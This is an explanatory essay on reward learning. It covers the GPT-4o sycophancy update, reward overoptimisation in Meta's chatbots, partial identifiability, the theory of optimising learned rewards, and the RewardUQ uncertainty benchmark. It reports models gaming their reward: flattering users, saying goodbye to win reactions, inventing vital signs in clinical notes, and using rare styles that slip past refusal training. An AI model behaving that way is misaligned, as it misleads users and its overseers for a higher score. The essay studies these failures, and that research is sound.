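Although each change had looked beneficial on its own, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

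An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes could combine in this way. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one under the original rewards, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favour of flattery. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.6 points, so testing the changes separately would not reveal that all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

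OpenAI did not publish the weights or a comparison with a model trained on everything except the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the March version was already sycophantic, so the April changes cannot be the whole explanation.

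OpenAI published stronger evidence in a later case. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentions. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher. A similar audit of the thumbs signal, comparing flattering and candid answers to the same prompts, would have given outsiders much better evidence about the April update.

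Han and colleagues ran a kind of comparison that OpenAI did not publish. They trained three versions of a chatbot, changing the weight on a reward model that predicts Love reactions but not the weights on helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
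|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

A separate reward model, trained on expert annotators' comparisons, supplied the helpfulness scores. These scores fell even though nobody had reduced the weight on helpfulness, which makes OpenAI's explanation that the primary signal had weakened plausible.

People often gave a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. As a result, the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing.

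A second team at Meta decided against training directly on such signals and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), they found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, and linked this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. People also tend to rate the final answer and leave clarifying questions unrated, which teaches a reward model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions.

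### Was the reward model uncertain?

The GPT-4o incident clearly shows narrow coverage and a release decision based on favourable averages. It is weaker evidence about reward uncertainty, because OpenAI published no estimate of how confident its reward signals were. The thumbs signal may have predicted thumbs-ups very well. If so, an accurate uncertainty estimate would not have revealed the mistake, which was to treat a thumbs-up as a sign that the answer was good for the person. Several reward models trained on the same ratings could have shared that mistake.

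The twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot is closer to a case of the reward model itself failing. Nie and colleagues measured how often their reward models scored a new version's answers above the previous version's. For version 12, this win rate was 70.7% on conversations from ordinary users but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In a week-long A/B test, the number of people using the chatbot hardly changed, and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%.

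Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model had low confidence. They inferred this from the disappointing trial and the gap between the two win rates, rather than from a direct measure of confidence. Meta's trial could expose the problem because engagement, which Meta wanted to increase, went down, whereas the measures of what users liked went up in OpenAI's trial.

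Meta's team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aims to keep the rate below 65%. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and engagement improved again. This suggests the rule may help prevent overoptimisation, but three versions are too few to establish the right threshold, and higher engagement does not mean that users were better off.

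## Why low test error does not guarantee good behaviour

The feeding robot's reward model predicted nearly 98% of held-out comparisons correctly, and the GPT-4o update did well in offline tests. Such results don't guarantee good behaviour, partly because people's choices don't fully determine a reward, even with unlimited data. More importantly, a policy optimized for a reward that is wrong about very few options can still do great harm.

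### What unlimited data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies an ideal case in which a person has a true reward and supplies unlimited data, generated exactly as the learning method assumes. Even then, several reward functions may fit the data perfectly, in which case more data of the same kind cannot identify the true one. This is called partial identifiability.

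Suppose people compare complete routes, their votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, and every possible pair receives many votes. Skalse and colleagues prove that the votes then fix the reward up to two kinds of change. The reward for events that the system can never reach is free to take any value. The reward can also change by potential shaping, which gives every state a credit Φ:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

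Here γ is the discount rate, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system gains a state's credit on arrival and loses it on leaving. If γ is close to 1 and a lobby has a credit of 5, a delivery robot gains 5 points on entering the lobby and loses 5 on leaving. Every complete route keeps the same total, so votes on complete routes cannot reveal the change, provided all starting states have the same credit. Otherwise, routes from different starts would shift by different amounts. Votes on short clips could reveal the change, because a clip may end in the lobby.

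Demonstrations from a perfect expert show which action is best but not by how much, so any reward with the same best actions fits them. The reward is almost unconstrained in places the expert never visits.

An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one, as long as mistakes that lose more reward are rarer according to a known rule. We can then infer how much reward each mistake loses from how often the expert makes it. Similarly, a 60–40 split in votes gives information about the reward margin that a ranking alone does not. Both inferences depend on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

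Even this expert's behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action. If an action is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 0, the expert acts as if both outcomes were worth 5.

### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues found that this holds for most of the data sources they studied when the system looks for an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. For example, the credit for the lobby does not change the best route.

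Comparisons between a language model's answers to the same prompt determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. This constant is harmless too, and discarding it can even help. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers numerical ratings in which each prompt adds its own offset, as when one exam question gets a stricter marker. Fitting the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt cancels the offset. It can also make the estimates noisier, so for linear models the raw ratings may work better when the offsets are small.

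Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose people rank three outcomes, and the robot must choose between the middle one for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. If the outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0, the certain option is better, since the gamble is worth 5 on average. If they are worth 10, 4 and 0, the gamble is better, even though the ranking is the same.

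Ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. Suppose a robot learns from an expert who sometimes crosses a wet floor, where 10% of crossings end in a fall. The expert's behaviour fixes the average reward of crossing at 4, but not how it divides between the two outcomes. In another building, half of all crossings end in a fall:

| Reward function | Safe crossing | Fall | Average with 10% falls | Average with 50% falls |
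|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | −50 | 4 | −20 |
| Another that fits | 0 | 40 | 4 | 20 |

The two rewards agree perfectly in the first building and disagree about as badly as possible in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a reward that fits such demonstrations perfectly may give the action any average value in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action.

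Comparisons would help here, because people could compare a safe crossing with a fall. They would not help with anything unreachable during training, such as the lava in Lavaland. The reward learned for such things depends mostly on how the learning method generalises.

Combining data sources reduces the ambiguity if each source rules out reward functions that the other allows. Most of the sources in the 2023 paper leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

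### One bad option in a thousand

These results hold in the limit of infinite data. Real data are finite, so the learned reward will be somewhat wrong, and we need to know how much harm that error can do.

The size of a learned reward's error is a poor guide to the behaviour it will produce. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that two rewards can be arbitrarily close numerically and still rank all policies in opposite orders. If turning left is worth 0.01 and turning right 0, a learned reward that swaps these values is off by only 0.01 but always scores the wrong turn higher. Conversely, multiplying a reward by 1,000 can create large errors without changing how it ranks policies.

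Lukas Fluri's summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses relative measures for both the error and the harm:

error = average over the training data of |learned reward − true reward| / (highest true reward − lowest true reward)

regret = (best policy's return − chosen policy's return) / (best policy's return − worst policy's return)

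A policy's return is the total discounted true reward it collects on average. Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. The error is an average over the data distribution, so each option is weighted by how often it appears in training.

Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution safe, for a permitted error ε and a regret limit L, if, for every reward model with an error of at most ε, a policy that maximises the learned reward has a regret below L. The distribution is unsafe if even one such reward model leads to a regret of L or more.

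Suppose a system has 1,000 options and each makes up 0.1% of the data. The true reward is 1 for 999 of them and 0 for the last. A reward model scores the 999 exactly right but gives the last option a score of 1.01. Its average error is 1.01 / 1,000, or about 0.001. A policy that maximises the learned reward picks the last option every time, so its regret is 1, the highest possible.

A policy that picked options at random would have a regret of only 0.001 with the same reward model. The error becomes harmful because the policy searches for the option with the highest score, which is the option the reward model gets wrong.

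Testing may not reveal the problem. A test on 1,000 randomly drawn options would miss the bad one 37% of the time. Even if the test included it, the average error would still be very low.

### When a small enough error is safe

Fluri and colleagues first prove that if every option has some probability of appearing in the data, then for any regret limit there is an error small enough to make the distribution safe.

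The proof uses the fact that a small average error limits the error on each option. An option that makes up 0.1% of the data contributes 0.001 times its own error to the average, so if the average error is 0.00001, that option is off by at most 0.01. As the average error shrinks, the learned reward approaches the true one everywhere, and once the average is small enough, the two have the same best policies.

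The required error can be extremely small, however. Fluri and colleagues prove that a distribution is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (share of the rarest option) × L,

and that this threshold is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. With 1,000 equally common options and a single decision to make, it comes to about 0.0007 × L. A guarantee of regret below 0.1 would need an average error below 0.00007, about a fourteenth of the error in the example.

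For language models, the threshold is so small that no test could confirm the error is below it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens, so the rarest answer's share is at most 1 in 10^500.

### Why realistic data are unsafe

In practice, engineers stop training once the error is acceptably low. Fluri and colleagues show that, for a fixed error threshold ε, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and everything that policy does makes up less than ε of the data.

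The proof constructs a reward model that matches the true reward everywhere except on the options the bad policy chooses, which it rates very highly. These options are so rare that the average error stays below ε, yet the bad policy is now the best one under the learned reward. The 1,000-option example is built the same way. The feeding robot's case was similar, because its recordings hardly ever showed the spoon behind the head.

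Fluri and colleagues illustrate the result with a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, some of which almost never occur, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could overrate that style with almost no effect on its average error, and the policy could then learn to use it.

Collecting different data does not always help. If at least 1/ε policies have high regret, and no two of them ever do the same thing in the same situation, then every data distribution is unsafe. With ε at 1%, a hundred such policies are enough, because at least one of them must account for no more than 1% of the data. Fluri and colleagues think this plausibly describes a chatbot with many harmful styles to choose from.

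When nothing restrains the policy, a set of linear inequalities on the options' shares of the data gives an exact test of whether the distribution is safe. Computing the inequalities requires knowing the true reward, so the test works only in toy problems.

### What a penalty on distance changes

Fluri and colleagues prove versions of both the positive and the negative result for training with a penalty on distance from a reference policy, such as the KL penalty used for language models.

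If the data cover every option and the reference policy could still be improved on under the penalised true reward, a small enough error in the learned reward guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy. This guarantee is modest, because if the reference policy has a regret of 0.4, the trained policy's regret is only guaranteed to be below 0.4.

The negative version concerns the worst policy among those that always take the same action in a given situation. The data are unsafe if everything this policy does makes up at most ε/(1 + C) of the data, where ε is the allowed error and C is a finite constant that depends on the penalty, the environment and the regret limit. If C were 9 and ε were 1%, the data would be unsafe once that share fell to 0.1%. The penalty can therefore make the condition for failure stricter, but it doesn't rule failure out.

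Fluri and colleagues show that, in RLHF with a KL penalty, answers sampled from the reference policy are unsafe training data if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect this to be common because a language model concentrates its probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

It may seem odd that rarity makes things worse, because a KL penalty makes rare answers harder to reach. The formula for the penalised policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ), explains it. Suppose all other answers have the same score. The table gives the lead in score that a bad answer needs in order to end up with half of the probability:

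| Starting probability | Lead needed | Lead × starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9τ | 0.0069τ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8τ | 0.000014τ |

Making the answer a thousand times rarer only doubles the lead it needs. If the reference policy also supplied the training data, a mistake that gives the answer this larger lead contributes about 1/500 as much to the average error as before.

### How likely is the worst case?

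The main objection is that this analysis considers only the worst case. A distribution counts as unsafe if one misleading reward model exists, however unlikely training is to produce it. Neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory suggests, and a network trained on many refusals may well give a low score to a harmful answer full of cat emojis.

Fluri and colleagues accept much of this. They write that deep learning should also do better than the worst case in reward learning, and that nobody yet knows how far these failures explain problems such as jailbreaks. They call their results only "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They defend their approach by arguing that treating the learning method as a black box was the only tractable assumption, and that systems capable of real harm ought to come with some minimal guarantee. They also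 cite the RLHF theorem as evidence that a specific method still has the problem.

That last reply seems to answer only part of the objection. The RLHF theorem accounts for the Bradley-Terry loss and the KL penalty, but it still concerns whether a misleading reward model exists, not whether a trained network would become one. The theorems rule out a guarantee based on test error alone, and only experiments can show how often the failure occurs.

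Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, provide some recent evidence. They study language models trained on the scores of an AI judge, after a small number of more reliable labels have been used to correct the judge. For a policy with a KL penalty of strength τ, they prove that

regret ≤ 1/(2τ) × coverage factor × error.

Regret here is how far the trained policy falls short of the ideal one on true reward minus the KL penalty. The error is the variance, on the labelled outputs, of the difference between the corrected score and the true reward. The coverage factor is based on the ratio of an output's probability under a policy to its share of the labelled data. It is the largest value this ratio takes for any output and any policy on a path between the trained policy and the ideal one. If the policy in the 1,000-option example moves almost entirely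 to the bad option, the ratio is about 1,000. Multiplying that by an error of about 0.001 gives about 1, so the low error provides no protection.

In one experiment, a Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer. It had to choose between the correct answer and the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. The same model, instructed to reward agreement, judged the answers and overrated the wrong ones. Optimising against this judge raised the error rate to 37.7%.

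Dandapanthula and colleagues then replaced the judge's scores with true scores for 256 answers sampled from the original model. The error rate stayed above 33%, because 97% of the sampled answers were correct and needed no repair. When they sampled the answers so that about half were wrong, the same number of labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

Dandapanthula and colleagues deliberately biased the judge in this experiment and calculated the optimised policy with a formula instead of training it. Their other experiment used real training and a less contrived judge. A small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge scored the notes for completeness. Inventing vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured, made a note look more complete. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs.

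When eight typical notes were used to correct the judge's instructions, training raised that share to 19.8%. With eight notes chosen to expose the judge's likely errors, it fell to 1.0%. These percentages are approximate because the reliable labels came from a stronger language model instead of physicians. Still, ordinary training found a rare error that the typical notes had left uncorrected, and nobody had designed the judge to make it.

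### Choosing among all the rewards that fit

If several rewards fit the data, a system can take all of them into account instead of settling on one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the collection of rewards that fit the feasible set. Most methods pick an arbitrary member and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the decision x that minimises

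the maximum, over all rewards r in the feasible set, of loss(r, x),

where loss(r, x) is what x would cost if r were the true reward. They call the smallest achievable maximum the uninformativeness of the data for the task. It tells an engineer whether the data are good enough or whether to collect more.

This is a quantitative version of the question Skalse and colleagues asked. Suppose two rewards fit the data. The first gives action 1 a value of 1 and action 2 a value of 0, and the second gives action 1 a value of 0.95 and action 2 a value of 1. The best action differs between them, so the ambiguity matters by the earlier standard. But a system that always takes action 1 loses at most 0.05 under either reward, which may be acceptable.

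In planning, the loss is the difference in return between x and the best policy under the same reward. Worst-case planning in inverse reward design instead uses the lowest reward itself. Adding a constant to a reward raises both returns equally, so their difference stays the same and the new criterion needs no reference point. In the earlier example with two actions and weights of 3 and −1, action 1 loses at most 1 and action 2 at most 3, both before and after the shift in the feature.

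The criterion is not necessarily cautious, though. In the small park, the sampled lava weights were −12, −3, 4 and 11. Crossing the lava loses at most 8 points compared with the better route, while the detour loses at most 15, because the unknown terrain might have been valuable. A robot that had to commit to one route under this criterion would therefore cross the lava.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much a person prefers one given policy to another, which is a narrower task than planning. It treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward. If Alice prefers one route to another, the preferred route's total reward must be at least as high as the other's. If she demonstrates a task, the total reward of her behaviour must be within a stated margin of the best possible.

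The algorithm then searches the rewards that satisfy every constraint for the one that makes the difference between the two policies smallest and the one that makes it largest. It alternates between adjusting the reward and raising the penalty on any constraint the reward violates. If the smallest and largest differences are m and M, the best estimate is the midpoint, (m + M)/2, and its worst-case error is (M − m)/2. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward satisfies every constraint by a margin.

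One demonstration of Rob-ReL used a simulated three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles along it. Alice's true rewards for the three objects were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and she gave six pieces of feedback. Rob-ReL compared a policy that always steered right with one that always steered left. Given her feedback, the difference in reward between the policies could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward function consistent with her feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

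The range includes zero, which means that the six pieces of feedback did not even settle which policy Alice preferred.

Rob-ReL treats each preference as certain, so one mistaken vote could exclude the true reward. It also needs limits on the possible rewards, which Lazzati and Metelli set at 0 and 1. For an option without data, those limits determine the answer. The votes on routes A and B do not constrain the delivery robot's weight on children. If its engineers allowed any weight from −20 to 20, route C could be from 13.4 points worse than route A to 26.6 points better. The midpoint would put route C 6.6 points ahead, the same margin as in the original fit, but now with a worst-case error of 20 points.

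## RewardUQ: can reward models report their own uncertainty?

Rob-ReL can bound its error because it uses known features and fixed limits on their weights. A language reward model normally gives each answer a single score, computed from thousands of unnamed features. *RewardUQ*, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich published in February 2026, compares four ways of estimating the epistemic uncertainty in that score.

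All four start with a language model that turns the prompt and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers describing the text. They then produce a reward r and an uncertainty u, which give a range for the reward:

lower bound = r − c × u

upper bound = r + c × u

The engineer chooses the multiple c. The methods differ in how they obtain u.

### Heads, adapters and dropout

The ensemble that needs the least compute keeps the language model frozen and trains 20 small networks, called heads, on its embeddings. Each head starts from different random values. The reward is the mean of the 20 scores, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation.

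In the delivery robot example, the heads disagree because of their random starting values. Suppose each head is a pair of weights, one for distance from cars and one for distance from children. Training on the votes brings the first weight to about 2.2 in every head but leaves the second at its starting value, so the heads disagree about children as much as they did before training. An ordinary penalty on large weights would pull the second weight to 0 in every head, and the heads would then agree about children even though the votes gave no information about them. *RewardUQ* instead penalises each head for moving away from its own starting values.

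The heads also need a common zero point, like the sampled rewards in Lavaland. Suppose one head scores two answers 1 and −1, and another scores them 101 and 99. Both heads score the first answer 2 points higher, but each answer's scores have a standard deviation of about 71 across the heads. *RewardUQ* uses the centring penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues. For three of the ten base models, the best settings the researchers found left out this penalty, so uncentred heads do not always drift apart in practice.

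A second kind of ensemble adjusts the language model itself, using low-rank adaptation. The original parameters stay fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices to the model's large matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million parameters, while a rank-16 adapter for it adds only about 131,000. *RewardUQ* trains eight adapters, each with its own linear head. Because the adapters change the embedding, the members can differ in which features of a text they represent as well as in how they weigh them.

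A standard deviation estimated from so few ensemble members is itself uncertain. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. The same formula gives 53% for eight adapters and 32% for 20 heads.

The third method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one trained network. Ordinary dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero during training, and Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this at prediction time. *RewardUQ* applies it just before the last layer of a model trained with DPO, computes the reward with 20 random selections, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the results.

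This spread can be largely unrelated to missing data. If the delivery robot's reward model is linear and gives children a weight of 0, dropping that feature changes nothing, so dropout shows no uncertainty about children. At a dropout rate of 10%, with the usual rescaling, route C would have an uncertainty of 3.7 and route A one of 1.5, only because C has a higher score. A large network is more complicated, but this example is a reason to test the method before trusting it.

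### A Bayesian head for three delivery routes

The fourth method, the Bayesian linear head, calculates its uncertainty from a formula. It scores an answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z, and its prior makes every weight normal with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The exact posterior has no simple form, so the method uses a Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable weights, measures how sharply the posterior curves around them, and substitutes the normal distribution with the same peak and curvature. The curvature is a matrix:

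H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

The sum runs over all comparisons, d is the winner's embedding minus the loser's, and p is the fitted probability that the winner would win. The uncertainty of an answer is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p), as some earlier work did. The factor changes whenever the weights do, so keeping it would mean recalculating the whole sum each time new votes arrive. Without it, H depends only on how often and how far the compared answers differed in each direction, not on which answers won.

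For the delivery robot, z consists of distance from cars and the presence of children. People compared only A and B, which differ by 1 unit of distance and not at all in children. With 100 votes and the earlier prior, which had a standard deviation of 10, λ is 0.01 and the formula becomes

u² = distance² / 100.01 + children² / 0.01.

| Route | Distance from cars | Children nearby | Reward | u after 100 votes | u after 10,000 votes |
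|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4.4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Route C has the highest reward and by far the highest uncertainty, and more votes on A and B barely change that uncertainty. The original fit included no such warning. The size of the uncertainty comes from the prior, just as the size of the heads' disagreement came from their starting values.

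Leaving out p(1 − p) makes the well-covered routes look more certain than they are. When p is 0.9, the factor is 0.09, and including it raises the standard error of the distance weight from 0.1 to the 0.33 that the votes justify. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the simplified formula understates the standard error by at least a factor of two wherever the votes outweigh the prior.

The warning also depends on c. *RewardUQ* sets c to 2 for the small heads and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Under a normal distribution, a range of two standard deviations either side of the mean contains the true value about 95% of the time, and half a standard deviation only 38%. At c = 0.5, route C's lower bound is 6.0 and route A's upper bound is 4.5, so the method would count C as confidently better. Under the posterior, however, C has only about a 75% chance of being better. At c =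 2, C's range runs from −9 to 31 and overlaps with A's.

The ranges can also overlap when there is hardly any doubt about which route is better. Suppose route D runs 4 units from cars and past the same children as route C. Route C beats it by 2.2 points whatever the weight on children, but each route has an uncertainty of 10, so their ranges overlap even at c = 0.5. Because the ranges are computed separately, the unknown weight doesn't cancel as it would in a direct comparison. Applying the formula to the difference between the embeddings would give an uncertainty of 0.1.

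### Right, wrong and confident

*RewardUQ* treats a prediction as confident if the reward ranges of the two answers do not overlap. It then sorts test comparisons by whether the prediction is confident and whether it matches the recorded preference. A good model makes many confident and correct predictions and few confident and wrong ones.

The ranking score combines these shares into one number:

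score = CT / (W + 0.2 × (1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2 × W)

Here CT is the share of confident and correct predictions, CF the share of confident and wrong ones, and W the share of correct predictions overall. With 0 in place of 0.2, the score would consider only how often correct and wrong predictions are confident, and ignore accuracy. With 1, it would simply be CT − CF. The value 0.2 is a compromise. Three invented models show its effect:

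| Model | Confident, correct | Unconfident, correct | Confident, wrong | Unconfident, wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, useful uncertainty | 50% | 30% | 4% | 16% | 0.48 |
| 80% accurate, no uncertainty | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 90% accurate, no uncertainty | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.62 |

If two reward models are equally accurate, the one with useful uncertainty estimates scores higher. But a more accurate model with no uncertainty estimates scores higher still, so a high score alone is not evidence that a model estimates its uncertainty well.

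Two further measures concern calibration. The expected calibration error groups predictions of similar probability, finds the gap between each group's average prediction and the share that came true, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size. If a group's predictions average 90% but come true 80% of the time, its gap is 10 points.

The calibration error of the bounds works similarly, but it counts only violations of the bounds. *RewardUQ* computes a range of probabilities for each comparison by putting the smallest and largest plausible reward margins into the Bradley-Terry formula. If the lower ends of a group's ranges average 85% and people prefer those answers 80% of the time, the error is 5 points. If the lower ends average 60%, there is no error. Ranges from 0% to 100% would therefore have zero error, so the benchmark also needs a measure that rewards confidence.

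### No best method

The researchers trained reward models on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and held back about 1,000 to choose settings. They repeated the training on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested all the models on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that the company Skywork had already tuned as reward models. The adapter ensemble and dropout need more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

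The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored lower than the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback.

The starting model often mattered more than the method. The small heads and the Bayesian head, which cannot change the embedding they receive, did much better on the Skywork models than on the general ones. On the general models, the adapter ensemble and dropout did better than these heads. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies could have improved their results by starting from a model already tuned for rewards. Part of that advantage comes from more data, since the Skywork models had learned from about 26 million comparisons, about 400 times as many as UltraFeedback supplied.

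Ranking scores improved less and less with model size, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence in larger models. However, confident errors still became rarer as models grew, only more slowly than confident correct predictions became more common. Smaller models' predictions cluster around 50%, and the few that are far from 50% tend to be slightly too extreme.

Calibration on RewardBench was reasonable, with errors mostly below 10% for the predictions and below 4% for the bounds. The researchers had required errors below 5% and 1% when choosing settings on UltraFeedback, so some calibration may have been lost on the new data. The small heads also became unstable on the largest general model, where the error of their bounds rose sharply.

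Some of the miscalibration may come from the labels. Hahami and colleagues point out that training on a single winner per pair treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference identically. They recommend recording the strength of each preference and fitting it with a loss such as squared error on the probability.

### Answers chosen for their high scores

*RewardUQ* does not train a policy on any of its reward models, because reinforcement learning adds complications that would make it hard to tell which uncertainty estimate was better. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether the estimates are reliable on the answers a policy finds when it searches for high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, argues that reliability on those answers is what matters.

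In the earlier example with 1,000 options, excellent calibration on 999 of them would not help if the model were confidently wrong about the remaining one.

More careful calibration on familiar data does not remove the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each answer an interval intended to contain the true reward with a chosen probability, and calibrates the intervals on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Once training moves the policy's answers away from that distribution, the calibration no longer guarantees that the intervals are wide enough.

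### Two answers with one embedding

The Bayesian head gave route C a high uncertainty because the engineers had recorded whether children were nearby. If they had recorded only distance from cars, route C would have had an uncertainty of 0.5 instead of 10, and the method would have been confident that C was better than A, even at c = 2. The formula depends only on the embedding z, so two options with the same embedding always get the same reward and uncertainty.

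A neural network can lose such a distinction even when nobody chose to leave it out. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input onto the features of a familiar one. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that an uncertainty-aware last layer cannot undo this, because the earlier layers may already have merged the two inputs. In that paper, constraining the earlier layers to keep different inputs a reasonable distance apart made the network better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

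None of the four methods in *RewardUQ* has such a constraint. The small heads are exposed to the same problem, because all 20 take the same frozen embedding as input and none can recover a difference that it lacks. An adapter ensemble is more likely to capture that difference, since its members can learn different representations of the text, though they may still share an error.

It is unclear whether starting from a reward-tuned model makes collapse more or less likely. Tuning on 26 million comparisons should teach the model many distinctions that people care about, but it does not train the model to keep distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting those comparisons. RewardBench scores cannot resolve this question unless the benchmark happens to test the missing distinction.

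### Spreads learned from labels

Another family of reward models learns uncertainty directly from labels, by training a network to output both a mean and a spread for each answer. This takes little compute because it needs only one network. But the spread may mostly measure how much people disagree, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, describe one version, URM. It learns from numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For a rating R, a predicted mean μ and a spread s, the loss is, up to a constant,

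log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²).

The loss is lowest when s² equals the average squared gap between the ratings and the mean. If half of the raters give an answer 2 and the other half give it 4, the best fit is a mean of 3 and a spread of 1. A million more ratings of the same kind would leave the spread at 1, because it measures disagreement in the data. The loss doesn't constrain the spread for an answer unlike anything in the data, so the network extrapolates.

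Lou and colleagues therefore describe URM's spread as aleatoric. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they still use an ensemble, training three URMs and taking the largest gap between their rewards.

The choice of loss can also shrink the predicted spread almost to zero. One version used a loss that draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating. For a predicted mean μ, spread s and rating R, this loss averages (μ − R)² + s², so a smaller spread always lowers it, and the spread shrank to around 0.01. This version ranked answers better on RewardBench, with 92.9% accuracy against 91.7%, but it modelled disagreement worse.

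Their test on unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence. They compared examples from the training data with multiplication problems, reasoning that language models are bad at arithmetic. The three problems they list, such as 233 × 6124, all come with the correct answer. URM's spread and the ensemble's disagreement were both much larger on multiplication. But the answers were bare numbers and the familiar examples were ordinary prose, so the unusual format may explain the difference.

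### A spread inferred from winners

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, which learns from comparisons alone to give each answer a normal distribution of rewards with mean μ and standard deviation s. The difference between two answers' rewards then has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and standard deviation √(s₁² + s₂²), and the predicted preference is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the distribution of this difference.

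Suppose the mean margin is 2 in favour of the answer that won the vote. With no spread, the model gives that vote a probability of 88%. If the margin is instead equally likely to be 0 or 4, the probability falls to 74%, the average of 50% and 98%. If the mean margin is 2 in favour of the losing answer, the same spread raises the vote's probability from 12% to 26%. Training therefore shrinks the spread when the model predicts a vote correctly and widens it when the model is wrong.

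This is a sensible response to conflicting votes, but it fails for the three people who all chose the same option. PURM would predict each of their votes correctly, so training would push the spread towards zero and the margin up. Three unanimous votes and three thousand would both lead to near certainty. The Bayesian head's uncertainty instead depends on how many comparisons varied in a given direction, regardless of which option won.

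Votes on a single pair cannot determine the spread of the reward margin, because they record only which option won. A 90% preference fits a margin of 2.2 with no spread just as well as it fits a margin of about 3.5 with a standard deviation of 2.

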